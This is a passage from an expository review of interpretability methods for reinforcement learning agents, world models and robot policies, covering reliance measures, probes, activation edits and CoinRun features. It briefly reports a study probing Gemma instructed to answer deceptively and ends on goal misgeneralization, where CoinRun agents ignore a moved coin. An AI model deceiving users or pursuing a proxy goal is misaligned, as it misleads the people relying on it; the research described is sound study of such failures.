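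The order of the frames is another source of information. Locatello and colleagues point to methods that use known relations between samples, and consider it reasonable to assume such relations are known for video. In Pong, the ball travels at a fairly steady speed while the paddles stop and start, so a method that uses these patterns might separate the ball from the paddles. Each reply depends on an assumption that may be wrong for a particular game. The actions also identify only what the agent controls, which doesn't include the ball. A β-VAE that treats recorded frames as separate images uses none of this information.

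If one of these methods worked perfectly, b would encode only the ball's height and p only the left paddle. This was already true in the example with the correlated latents, and the researcher's explanation was still false. Better disentangling would protect her against the rotation, but not against attributing the agent's behaviour to a latent it doesn't rely on.

### Putting a number on reliance

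To compare latents, it helps to say how much the agent relies on each. A natural measure is the expected change in the action distribution when one latent is set to another value:

R_i = E[ d( π(· | z), π(· | z with z_i replaced by z_i′) ) ]

Here z is the latent representation of a randomly chosen frame from the agent's play, and z_i′ is the value of latent i in another randomly chosen frame. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. R_i is 0 if replacing z_i with z_i′ never changes the action probabilities, and it can't exceed 1. A replacement that raises the probability of turning left from 0.05 to 0.90, and doesn't raise the probability of any other action, contributes 0.85.

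For the agent that follows the left paddle, R is 0 for b and 0.5 for p, since a random replacement for p has the opposite sign half of the time. For the agent that follows the ball's height, R is 0.5 for b and 0 for h. After the rotation, R for this second agent is one third for both u and v. So the measure still depends on the coordinates.

Replacing one of two correlated latents also creates impossible combinations. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference between p and b has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a representation with p = 2 and b = −2 is about nine standard deviations from the mean difference. The policy never encountered such a state in training, so its output there is little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary play. The experimenter can instead take replacements for p only from frames with nearly the same b. The combinations are then realistic, but the replacements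 are so close to the original values that R for p falls from 0.5 to about 0.2, and it would fall almost to zero if the correlation were near 1.

Redundancy can hide reliance. Suppose three latents all carry the height of the ball, and the policy acts on the middle value of the three. Changing only one latent never changes the action, so R is 0 for each, yet the agent depends entirely on the ball's height. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, warns that unchanged behaviour after information is removed doesn't show that the model never used it. A change in behaviour can be ambiguous too, because the removal may have damaged other information. Changing several latents together would expose the redundancy, but 20 latents have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets.

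The effect of one latent on the agent's action can also depend on the others. A sensible Pong agent moves up if the ball is higher than its paddle, so when its paddle is at the very bottom, it moves up wherever the ball is. A traversal of ball height from that frame would suggest that the ball doesn't matter, while a traversal from a frame with the paddle in the middle would suggest that only the ball matters. Averaging over many frames gives a fairer overall score, but explaining a single action requires the result for the frame in which the agent took it.

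Experimenters who edit the internal states of game-playing agents face all of these problems. The measure is still useful, particularly for rejecting explanations. An explanation that names a readable latent is very likely wrong if R is 0 when that latent is changed realistically, both alone and together with any latents that carry the same information.

### Decoding a quantity and steering with it

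Researchers often train a probe to read some quantity from the agent's internal state, without changing the latents, and take the probe's success as evidence that the agent represents that quantity. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three claims of increasing strength and tests them on π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images, readings from a robot's body and a written instruction into movements. The version tested learned its tasks from demonstrations, so it isn't strictly a reinforcement learning agent. The quantity probed was task progress, measured as the fraction of the time remaining.

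| Claim | Test | Result for task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly decodable | A probe reads the quantity from new recordings of the same kind | Yes (R² = 0.95) |
| Strongly decodable | The same probe stays correct after a change to the input that changes the right answer | No, though a retrained probe did better |
| Steerable | Shifting the internal state along the probe's direction changes the actions as a real change in the quantity would | No |

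To test strong decodability, the researchers changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" while keeping the images the same. The arm was still moving towards the pear, so it was making no progress on the new task, but the probe's reading hardly changed. They then trained a second probe on a deeper layer, using examples with swapped instructions labelled as zero progress. This probe did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary recordings was only 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, although their definition requires using the same probe without retraining.

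The retrained probe's success seems doubtful as an explanation of the robot's behaviour. When the instruction named a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten trials. When two fruits swapped positions, it grasped the correct one in only 3 of 18 trials and otherwise reached for the old position. The robot was following a memorised layout. The retrained probe could detect the instruction in the policy's internal state even though the policy did not act on it. In this respect, the probe that failed the stricter test matched the behaviour better.

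The steering test adds (Δ/‖w‖²)w to the internal state z, which raises the reading of a probe that computes w · z + c by exactly Δ. Bhardwaj and colleagues used this at the first layer to raise the probe's estimate of progress by a fifth of the task. Probes on the later layers registered no change, and the robot did not start acting as it would at a later stage. This is weak evidence that the policy makes no use of progress, as the researchers more or less acknowledge, because they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of shift. The policy may get the same information from another part of its internal state.

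A decodable quantity can be useful without being steerable. An alarm, for example, needs only a reliable correlation, whereas an explanation has to identify what produced the action. The progress probe worked well as an alarm because its reading stalled when the camera images became blurred or noisy. When tested on kinds of image corruption that the rival detectors had not trained on, it ranked a corrupted episode above a normal one about 96 per cent of the time.

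Probes can also miss the reason for a change in behaviour. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) gave a planner the exact state of a cart and pole as its latents, then added noise to the model that predicts the next state. The reward fell, but probes still recovered the physical state perfectly.

### Measurements from language models

Two studies of language models measured how far readability and influence diverge. Their methods could carry over to reinforcement learning agents, though their numbers don't. Both use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal state as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. People can often name these features, much as they can name the latents of a β-VAE.

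In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively by answering "True" or "False". A probe could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features twice, first by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and then by how strongly a small change in it affected the model's preference between the two answers. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

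They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own reading by 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the shared features.

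The paper's title suggests a sharper split than its results support. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. When the researchers chose 16 features by both their activity and their alignment with the probe, the flips rose to 17.6 per cent. It would be a mistake to assume that the features that align best with the probe drive the answer. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. These results come mainly from one model and one layer.

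The same experiment shows that features can interact. Removing 96 shared features flipped 31 per cent of the answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10 per cent, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answers in the opposite direction.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 sparse autoencoders trained on three language models. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. They scored steering by amplifying features while the language model the autoencoder was trained on generated text. A judge model then rated whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent.

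The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders is therefore also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The association disappeared when the researchers selected the features with the largest effect on the model's next-word predictions.

This comparison ranks whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show that any particular readable feature lacks influence. As with the back-flip of Yang and colleagues' robot, amplifying a feature tests whether it can control behaviour, not whether behaviour normally depends on it. Barez and colleagues note that steering may work through several features at once or through unintended pathways. Even so, a τ of 0.3 is too low to justify using readability as a substitute for measured influence.

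### Whether training discards what the policy doesn't use

One sensible objection is that if a latent feeds the policy and still carries information about the ball at the end of training, the agent presumably needs that information. A network has limited capacity and training rewards it for good play, so training would otherwise have used that capacity for something more useful.

Whether this is right depends on the training objective. Consider an objective like that of Yang and colleagues, which adds a VAE's objective to the policy's with a small weight α. Let g be the gain for the agent's play from storing a piece of information in a latent, r the gain in the log-probability of the reconstructed image, and k the KL cost. Storing the information pays if

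g + α(r − βk) > 0.

If the policy doesn't use the information, g is 0 and the condition becomes r > βk, which doesn't depend on α. For example, if a latent for the scoreboard has a KL cost of 3.8 nats and β is 10, as in Yang and colleagues' Breakout experiments, encoding the scoreboard has to improve the log-probability of the image by more than 38. That is easy for something that covers hundreds of pixels. Training therefore keeps the scoreboard in the latents even if the policy never uses it, however small α is.

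The objection does better in other arrangements, though not in all of them.

| How the latents were trained | What happens to information the policy doesn't use |
|---|---|
| Reward, with a KL penalty and no decoder | Training removes it, unless it helps to estimate value |
| Reward only | Nothing adds it and nothing removes it |
| Reward and reconstruction | It stays if it improves the picture enough |
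| Reconstruction first, then a frozen encoder | It stays, because training the policy can't change the encoder |

Even an agent trained only on reward may have readable units that it doesn't use. If the policy and value outputs give a unit no weight, the weights leading into that unit receive no training signal, so they don't change. A random mixture of pixels still contains information about the scene, which a probe may recover. Barez and colleagues also mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use.

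A latent can also be useful for estimating value but irrelevant to the choice of action. One example is a latent for whether the ball has passed the agent's paddle. Once it has, no action can save the point, but the value estimate has to be low.

Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a world model's latent state can be good enough to predict future observations and still lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions, and that a compact state suited to control can leave out most of what a realistic picture needs. The argument is conceptual and the paper reports no experiments, but it is consistent with Guei and colleagues' finding that MuZero played Breakout well from latents whose decoded pictures lacked the ball.

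The objection is most convincing for latents shaped only by reward and value, which are generally the hardest to turn into pictures. Adding a reconstruction loss makes latents easier to read, but it can also make them retain information that the policy never uses.

Even where the objection holds, it shows only that the agent uses the latent somewhere in its play, not necessarily in the frame that someone wants explained. The latent's name may also be wrong. If one latent combines the ball with the left paddle, training could preserve it only because the agent needs the paddle information, and someone looking at the decoded frames could still name it after the ball.

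## Evidence from editing the agent's internal state

The direct way to find out whether an agent relies on something in its latents is to change it while the agent plays. Most experiments of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Find a quantity in the agent's internal state that people can read, usually with a probe.
2. Predict what the agent would do if the quantity had a different value.
3. Change the internal state to encode that value, and let the agent carry on.
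4. Compare its behaviour with an untouched run from the same starting position, and with a run in which the internal state received a random change of the same size.

The random change shows what an arbitrary disturbance of the same size as the edit does. Yang and colleagues' back-flip experiment lacked this control. Any change in the agent's behaviour after an edit shows that the network uses that part of its state for something, but only a change in the predicted direction supports the name people gave the quantity.

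### Reading a plan in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies all of these steps to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement learning and has no world model. Researchers had still suspected that agents of this design plan, because they solve more levels when given extra computing time before their first move.

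The agent has three recurrent layers. Each layer keeps a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board, and updates it three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans would store two things about each square:

- whether it will step onto the square later in the episode, and from which direction
- whether it will push a box off the square later in the episode, and in which direction

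Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers came from recordings of what the agent went on to do. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the answers for a square from its 32 numbers. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself.

The probes did far better with the agent's memory than with the raw board. This comparison favours the memory somewhat, because a single square of the raw board contains no information about nearby walls and boxes, while the agent's layers have already combined information from many squares. The decoded answers are more convincing when drawn on the board as arrows, because they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing.

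The paths also develop over time. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, several paths grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a longer path replaces a short one that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately as the computation went on.

### Sending the agent the long way round

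This evidence does not show that the agent relies on the arrows, so Bush and colleagues tested this using levels with a short and a long solution. In "agent-shortcut" levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by two routes. In "box-shortcut" levels, three boxes start next to their targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either of two routes. When its internal state is not edited, the agent takes the short route.

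Their edit uses the probe's own weights. If w is the vector that the probe uses to score the answer "never", and g is the agent's memory for a square, the edited memory is

g′ = g + w.

The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added a vector for the direction that leads along it. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of about the same length from probes with random weights. They tested five trained and five random probes on 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with standard deviations across the five probes.

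| Layer edited | Agent shortcut, trained | Agent shortcut, random | Box shortcut, trained | Box shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 (± 0.5) | 33.7 (± 32.7) | 56.2 (± 1.4) | 31.5 (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 (± 1.9) | 29.8 (± 36.8) | 72.7 (± 1.1) | 30.9 (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 (± 0.0) | 27.8 (± 37.9) | 80.6 (± 2.4) | 4.1 (± 5.4) |

The 98.8 per cent result, which looks like the best, needs to be compared with the random edits. The five random edits had success rates with a mean of 27.8 per cent and a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one rate was above two thirds. So at least one random vector sent the agent the long way round in most levels. These levels have only two routes, so anything that keeps the agent off the short one will probably send it along the other.

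The box-shortcut result for layer 3 is better evidence. Editing that layer with the trained vectors made the agent push the box along the long route and still finish the level four times out of five, while random edits almost never did. The trained edits also changed the arrows on squares the researchers had not touched, as one would expect if the agent had formed a different plan. In layer 1, the gap between trained and random edits is much smaller.

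### What the arrows explain

The arrows meet the four requirements for an explanation better than the decoded scenes of driving agents and Pong players do. Anyone who knows the game can read them. The agent relies on the arrows, or at least on something else that the probe vectors change at the same time.

The arrows also partly explain actions by their later consequences. If the agent walks away from a box, it may be going round to push it from the other side, and the arrows show that push several moves before it happens. A latent that encodes only the current scene couldn't provide this explanation. But the arrows don't show why the agent prefers one route to another. If the short route is marked "never", a reader can tell that the agent won't take it, but not whether a wall blocks it or whether taking it would leave another box stuck. Bush and colleagues do have evidence that the agent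 drops bad plans, but it consists of selected examples.

The study did not test whether seeing the arrows helps people predict what the agent will do. It probably would, since the probes learned to predict the agent's future moves.

A more general reason for caution is that the researchers chose the two questions in advance, and Sokoban suits those questions unusually well because the agent's memory has the same layout as the board. Researchers could not use such a layout to decide where to look in a driving agent with 288 latents and no grid.

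### From stored plans to the weights that build them

Finding a plan with a probe doesn't show how the network made it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) looked for the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network, also trained by reinforcement learning without a world model. It found that the network stores its future moves in particular channels of its memory, which the paper calls path channels. Each channel has one number per square, so it can be drawn as a map of the board. The small filters that connect these channels encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned model of the game.

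A simplified case shows how this can produce a plan. Suppose one channel stands for "push right" and a box is on the second square of a row. The filter passes positive activation from each square to the next one on the right, extending the path over the third and fourth squares. The fifth square is a wall, and the network gives it a negative value. The same filter carries this negative value back to the fourth square and then the third, where it cancels the end of the path. A path that leaves the row earlier can then take over. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

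This explanation goes beyond the arrows because it includes why a route was rejected. There was a wall, and its negative value spread. It is also the most detailed account so far of how a reinforcement learning agent turns a readable internal quantity into an action. However, the researchers call their reverse-engineering partial, and it required closely studying individual weights in a small network that plays one puzzle game.

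Edits had already worked on a simpler quantity two years earlier. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. They identified eleven channels that track the cheese's location. By changing these channels, for example by inserting activation at another square, they could control where the agent went, but only partly. They concluded that the network's representation of its goal is spread out and stored more than once. With this kind of redundancy, editing a single channel can have little effect even when the agent relies on the information in it.

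### Edits that have to survive the next prediction

The Sokoban and maze agents act directly on the edited state. In a world model, each predicted state is also the input for the next prediction, so a correction can fade or spread after the experimenter stops editing. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) measured this for the world models of DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on three tasks: the survival game Crafter, the platform game CoinRun, and Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole.

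In each test, the world model starts from real observations and predicts several frames. The researchers then edit its internal state once, and the model predicts another eight frames on its own. They compare these frames with those from an unedited copy given the same actions and random noise. The score is how much more accurate the edited model is than the unedited copy, averaged over the eight frames. One measure of accuracy is how much of the terrain in CoinRun the model predicts correctly.

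Yao and colleagues tested two kinds of edit. The first copies in the true activation, which the model computes from the frame the environment produced. This requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a practical tool, but it shows how much an edit at that point could achieve. The second is fitted to training examples and estimates the correction without using that frame. They tried ten editors of this kind, including some based on probes, average differences between states, and small neural networks.

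| World model | Task | True activation | Best of ten fitted editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | +10.76 | +0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | +9.01 | +0.32 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | +4.14 | +2.25 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | +1.24 | +0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | +0.92 | +3.22 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | +1.20 | +0.38 |
| STORM | Crafter | +3.62 | +2.06 |
| STORM | Cartpole | +8.90 | +0.66 |
| STORM | CoinRun | +3.35 | +0.44 |

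The figures are percentage points. Copying in the true activation helped in all nine combinations of model and task, and beat the best fitted editor in eight. The last column overstates how well the fitted editors work, because it shows the best of ten, chosen after the fact. Many of their gains are too small to distinguish from zero. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 did worse on the test data than on the validation data used to tune them, and 25 went from helping in validation to doing harm in testing.

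One of the fitted editors inverts a probe that reads the scene from the internal state, to find the change to that state that would make the probe's reading correct. The test favoured this editor because it scored the same features that the probe read. In eight of the nine combinations, though, the editor's effect on later frames was between −0.13 and +0.21 points. Another editor, which pushes the state along the probe's directions without inverting the probe, did better in some cases and was the best of the ten for DIAMOND in CoinRun. Still, being able to read a quantity from a world model was mostly not enough to correct that quantity.

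These scores measure the accuracy of predicted images, not behaviour. The actions were fixed in advance, so no policy responded to an edit. Restoring a single small obstacle could change the agent's next action even if correcting ten points' worth of terrain would change none. Yao and colleagues could have tested this for DreamerV3 by giving its policy the edited and unedited states and comparing the action probabilities, since its trained policies had produced the test episodes for Crafter and Cartpole.

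The results help show where a model keeps information that lasts beyond one step. DreamerV3's state consists of latents sampled at random at each step and a recurrent memory. The researchers edited the sampled latents, then at the next step restored one part of the state to its unedited value. Most of the edit's later effect survived when they restored the sampled latents, but it disappeared when they restored the memory. A researcher who runs traversals only on the sampled latents could therefore miss most of what the model carries forward from earlier frames. In DIAMOND, the newest generated frame carried most of the effect, and in STORM both the latents and the stored history carried it.

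Yao and colleagues suspected that the fitted editors did badly because they had learned to correct the current frame but not its consequences, so they retrained one editor to reduce the error in the next four frames instead. For DIAMOND in Cartpole, the editor's gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points, but in CoinRun it went from a small gain to a loss of 1.17. The retrained version did better in five of nine combinations, which only weakly supports their explanation.

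### An effective edit without a readable meaning

A month earlier, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, had more success in a much simpler world, with two discs that can collide and no agent. Their world model predicts the discs' motion and has a state of 192 numbers. They wanted to change one disc's velocity with a single edit to this state, and then let the model predict twelve more steps.

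They first recorded how the state differs between pairs of runs that are identical except for one disc's velocity. They then extracted the few directions that account for most of the variation across 1,024 such differences. A linear formula gives the distance to move the state along each direction for a requested change in velocity. They needed more than two directions, and four were enough.

To check the result, Liu and Chen applied the method, unchanged, to three newly trained models. In two of them, the edit met every criterion in at least 86 per cent of the test cases. In the third, it fell short on runs without a collision, at 71 per cent. Random edits of the same size failed in all three models. Edits aimed at the wrong disc also failed to produce the requested motion. This control is in some ways stricter than a random edit because it rules out the possibility that any sensible-looking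 edit would work.

Liu and Chen stress that the four unnamed directions need not correspond to velocity or anything else a person would recognise, and each trained model has its own set. They estimate that less than 3 per cent of an edit's effect remains within the four directions one step later, because the effect spreads through the rest of the state. A few numbers can therefore control a network's predictions without being readable, and a search limited to readable latents would miss these four directions.

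The same study shows why editing experiments need controls. When Liu and Chen tried to edit a disc's position instead of its velocity, the predicted motion came close enough to the target to pass their basic test on all three models. But random edits and no edit at all also passed, presumably because the requested shifts were small. Without these comparisons, the position edit would have appeared to succeed on every model.

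### Named features in robot and driving policies

Most of the recent work of this kind on control policies is on vision-language-action models such as π0.5, the robot policy that Bhardwaj and colleagues probed. These models learn to imitate recorded movements of robots controlled by experts, so they aren't reinforcement learning agents, and reward didn't shape their features.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) give an early example in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They named single neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the network's state, by looking up the words that each vector makes most likely. They then set groups of neurons with a common theme, such as "slow", to a fixed value while the policy ran.

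In simulation, the "fast" groups made the arm move on average about 28 per cent further than the "slow" groups. On a real arm, "low" and "slow" had the expected effect, while "high" and "fast" gave about the same result as no edit. Random groups had little effect. The speed test on the real arm measured only the movements that the edited policy proposed, because the robot carried out the unedited policy's movements. The real-arm tests therefore give evidence that the policy responds as the name implies for two of the four names.

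Sparse autoencoders, which Tiwari and colleagues used on a language model, have since become the more common tool. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used much stricter rules than usual for naming features. They recorded when each concept on a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", was true. They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true nearly every time the feature was active, and if the name also held with at least 90 per cent precision on episodes not used to choose it. They report that an earlier study by Swann and colleagues, in which people named features by looking at the episodes, found that at most one feature in ten was general and that most responded to a narrow set of episodes.

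Ahmed and colleagues then held single features at a high value while the robot acted. In the policy OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 features named after a movement, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Holding other features at a similarly high value barely moved the arm.

In a second policy, π0.5, holding the feature for "moving in the positive x direction next" at a high value reduced the share of such steps from 36 to 6 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for random features. The feature is active when the arm is about to move in that direction, but raising it pushes the arm the opposite way. The researchers say that the name is still right because it identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. That seems too generous, since it would be false to explain a movement by saying "the arm went that way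 because this feature was active". Experimenters should therefore predict the direction of an effect as well as its size.

These features were meant to explain failures. For example, if the robot's gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, and the feature for "gripper closing next" is active while the feature for "gripper near the bowl" is not, the system reports a decision to close too early. That explanation depends equally on features for decisions, which describe the action about to happen, and features for the state of the scene, such as "gripper near the bowl". But the researchers used editing to test only the decision features. The features were very good at flagging failures, but when a language model turned the record of active features into a written diagnosis, it named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA. The researchers attribute this to gaps in their list of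 concepts.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied a similar method to a driving model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer just before the part of the model that scores possible paths for the car. Such models learn from recordings of human driving. Some learn by imitation, and others by offline reinforcement learning, in which the model never drives during training but can still receive scores for paths the human driver didn't take.

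To find out which features matter, they replace one feature at a time with its average value and measure how much the scores change:

I = E[ |f(z) − f(z with z_i replaced by its average)| ]

Here f(z) is one of the model's scores, for instance for avoiding collisions. This measures reliance, but compares each value with the average rather than with a value from another scene. It covers features whether or not a person can interpret them. The researchers name features from the scenes in which a feature is most active or contributes most to the score. When they suppressed features associated with errors, the models scored better on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. Some influence is expected, because the edited layer feeds straight into the scores. It is more informative that the direction of the effect matched the errors associated with the features.

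Only one of these studies clearly involves a reinforcement learning agent, and it did not edit the agent's internal state. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent learned first from worked examples and then from reward. It tends to try one rule and switch if the game rejects its move, and the researchers found features that match stages of this strategy. For example, one feature is active when the agent starts an episode by putting a circle into bucket 1, which is right about half the time.

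The study used the autoencoder only to analyse recorded states and never fed a changed feature back into the agent. The features would tend to match the agent's actions even if they did not explain them, because the states came from the points where the agent produces its choice and the autoencoder was trained partly to predict the agent's action scores. A small additional experiment could have tested whether the "bucket 1" feature affects behaviour by holding it at zero and counting where the circles went.

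### States that ordinary play never produces

Many of these edits put the network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Ahmed and colleagues kept a feature at a fixed multiple of its highest recorded value for a whole episode. Bush and colleagues added the same vector to the same squares at every step. They compared their trained vector with a random one of the same length, which controls for the size of the disturbance, but both vectors may still push the network outside its normal range. If so, the edit is only weak evidence of how the agent normally works, as with the back-flip.

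The reversed effect in π0.5 isn't just the result of making changes that are too large, though. The calculated effect of very small changes was in the same direction as that of large ones.

A subtler objection comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), a paper about language models. They argue that an edit can work through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but plays no part in its ordinary variation. The Pong agent that follows the left paddle can illustrate this. Let p be the height of the left paddle, and add two further units:

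- a encodes the height of the ball, and the policy gives it no weight.
- d is zero in every frame of ordinary play, and the policy gives it a large weight.

The agent moves up if p + d is above zero. In ordinary play, a reading along the direction that combines a and d equally tracks the ball perfectly, because d never varies. An experimenter takes a frame with p = −1 and a low ball (a = −2), and edits the agent's internal state along this direction until the reading matches that of a frame with a high ball (a = 2). The edit changes both units by the same amount, so a goes from −2 to 0 and d goes from 0 to 2. Then p + d is 1, and the agent moves up instead of down.

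The agent ignores the ball, but the experiment seems to show that it relies on the ball, since the reading tracks the ball and changing the reading changed the action exactly as predicted. A random edit would probably not expose this mistake, because most random directions in a large network contain very little of d. Copying the full values of both units from the other frame would expose it, because this gives a = 2 and d = 0, and the agent still moves down.

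In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can include reasonable explanations. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov's group had found in practice to the way that group trained and tested its edits. The first point seems right. Networks often store a quantity along a direction that later layers read only in part, and that alone doesn't make an edit misleading. The trouble in the Pong example is that d never varies in ordinary play, which an experimenter can check by recording it.

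The danger also depends on how the researchers found their direction. A search for the direction that changes the output most will favour units like d, and some of the fitted editors in *RolloutFaith* learn in roughly this way. A unit that never varies doesn't help a probe that only has to read a quantity, or a sparse autoencoder that has to reconstruct ordinary states. This makes a dormant pathway a less likely explanation for the Sokoban results. So does the finding that a similar network builds its plans in channels that it uses in every game.

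A further experiment in Sokoban could address both worries. Researchers would record the agent's memory for the squares along a short route blocked by a wall, then copy all 32 numbers for each square into the agent's memory in the same level without the wall. Every copied value would come from ordinary play. If the agent still took the long way round, neither an extreme value nor a dormant unit could easily explain this.

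## Evidence from changing the environment

An experimenter can also test an explanation by changing the game instead of the network. Suppose the explanation is that an agent runs to the right because a coin lies there. If the coin is moved to the left, the agent should run left. If it still runs to the right, the explanation is wrong, however clearly the coin shows up in the decoded pictures.

In this kind of test, the agent's own encoder produces the latents, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess which latent values to change. The test also doesn't require access to the network's weights. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game. Two groups of researchers reached seemingly opposite conclusions about the game's coin.

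### Readable features in a CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and pits of lava to reach a coin at the right-hand end of the level. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. The coin is the only reward, so the agent's value estimate is roughly its estimated chance of completing the level.

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues analysed a network that they had trained on this game. It sees one small frame at a time, has no memory, and outputs a policy and a value. They looked for readable features in the third of its five convolutional layers, which describes each position in the image with 32 numbers, called channels:

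1. They calculated how much each number in the layer contributes to the value estimate. The contribution is the number itself times the average slope of the value estimate with respect to it, as the whole layer rises from zero to its actual state. A number of 2 with an average slope of 0.03 contributes 0.06.
2. They collected these contributions over a few thousand frames and used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table by combining a few patterns, to reduce the 32 channels to a handful of features.
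3. They named each feature after the parts of frames to which it responded most strongly, such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" or "enemy moving left".

The coin feature usually raised the value estimate, and the hazard features usually lowered it. The features also helped explain errors. In one frame the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent, apparently because the network misclassified a yellow-brown background shape beside a wall as a coin.

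To check the feature names, the researchers changed the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received a chosen feature. They then ran each edited network on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause. The table gives failures as a percentage of all levels.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
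| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

This is good evidence that the agent relies on both features, and that their names are roughly right. Deaths from right-moving enemies also rose in the last row, perhaps because enemies can change direction. But the edited network must have had another way of detecting buzzsaws, since the original network failed 32 per cent of levels because of them when the researchers made them invisible in the game.

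They did not run this test on the coin feature.

Hilton and colleagues also proposed a "diversity hypothesis", which holds that readable features for an aspect of a game appear only if training varies that aspect enough, and usually appear if it does. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the features they could read were about objects, which fits the hypothesis. To test it, they varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features of each network. The figures below are averages.

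| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The judges could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

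Even 100,000 levels leave one thing constant, which is that the coin is always at the end.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random but reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles and enemies competently.

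Langosco and colleagues used a later version of CoinRun and a deeper network than Hilton's group had used in 2020, and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Hilton's group had trained for about two billion steps on the original version, which displays the agent's speed in a corner of each frame, and had used a network designed to be easier to interpret.

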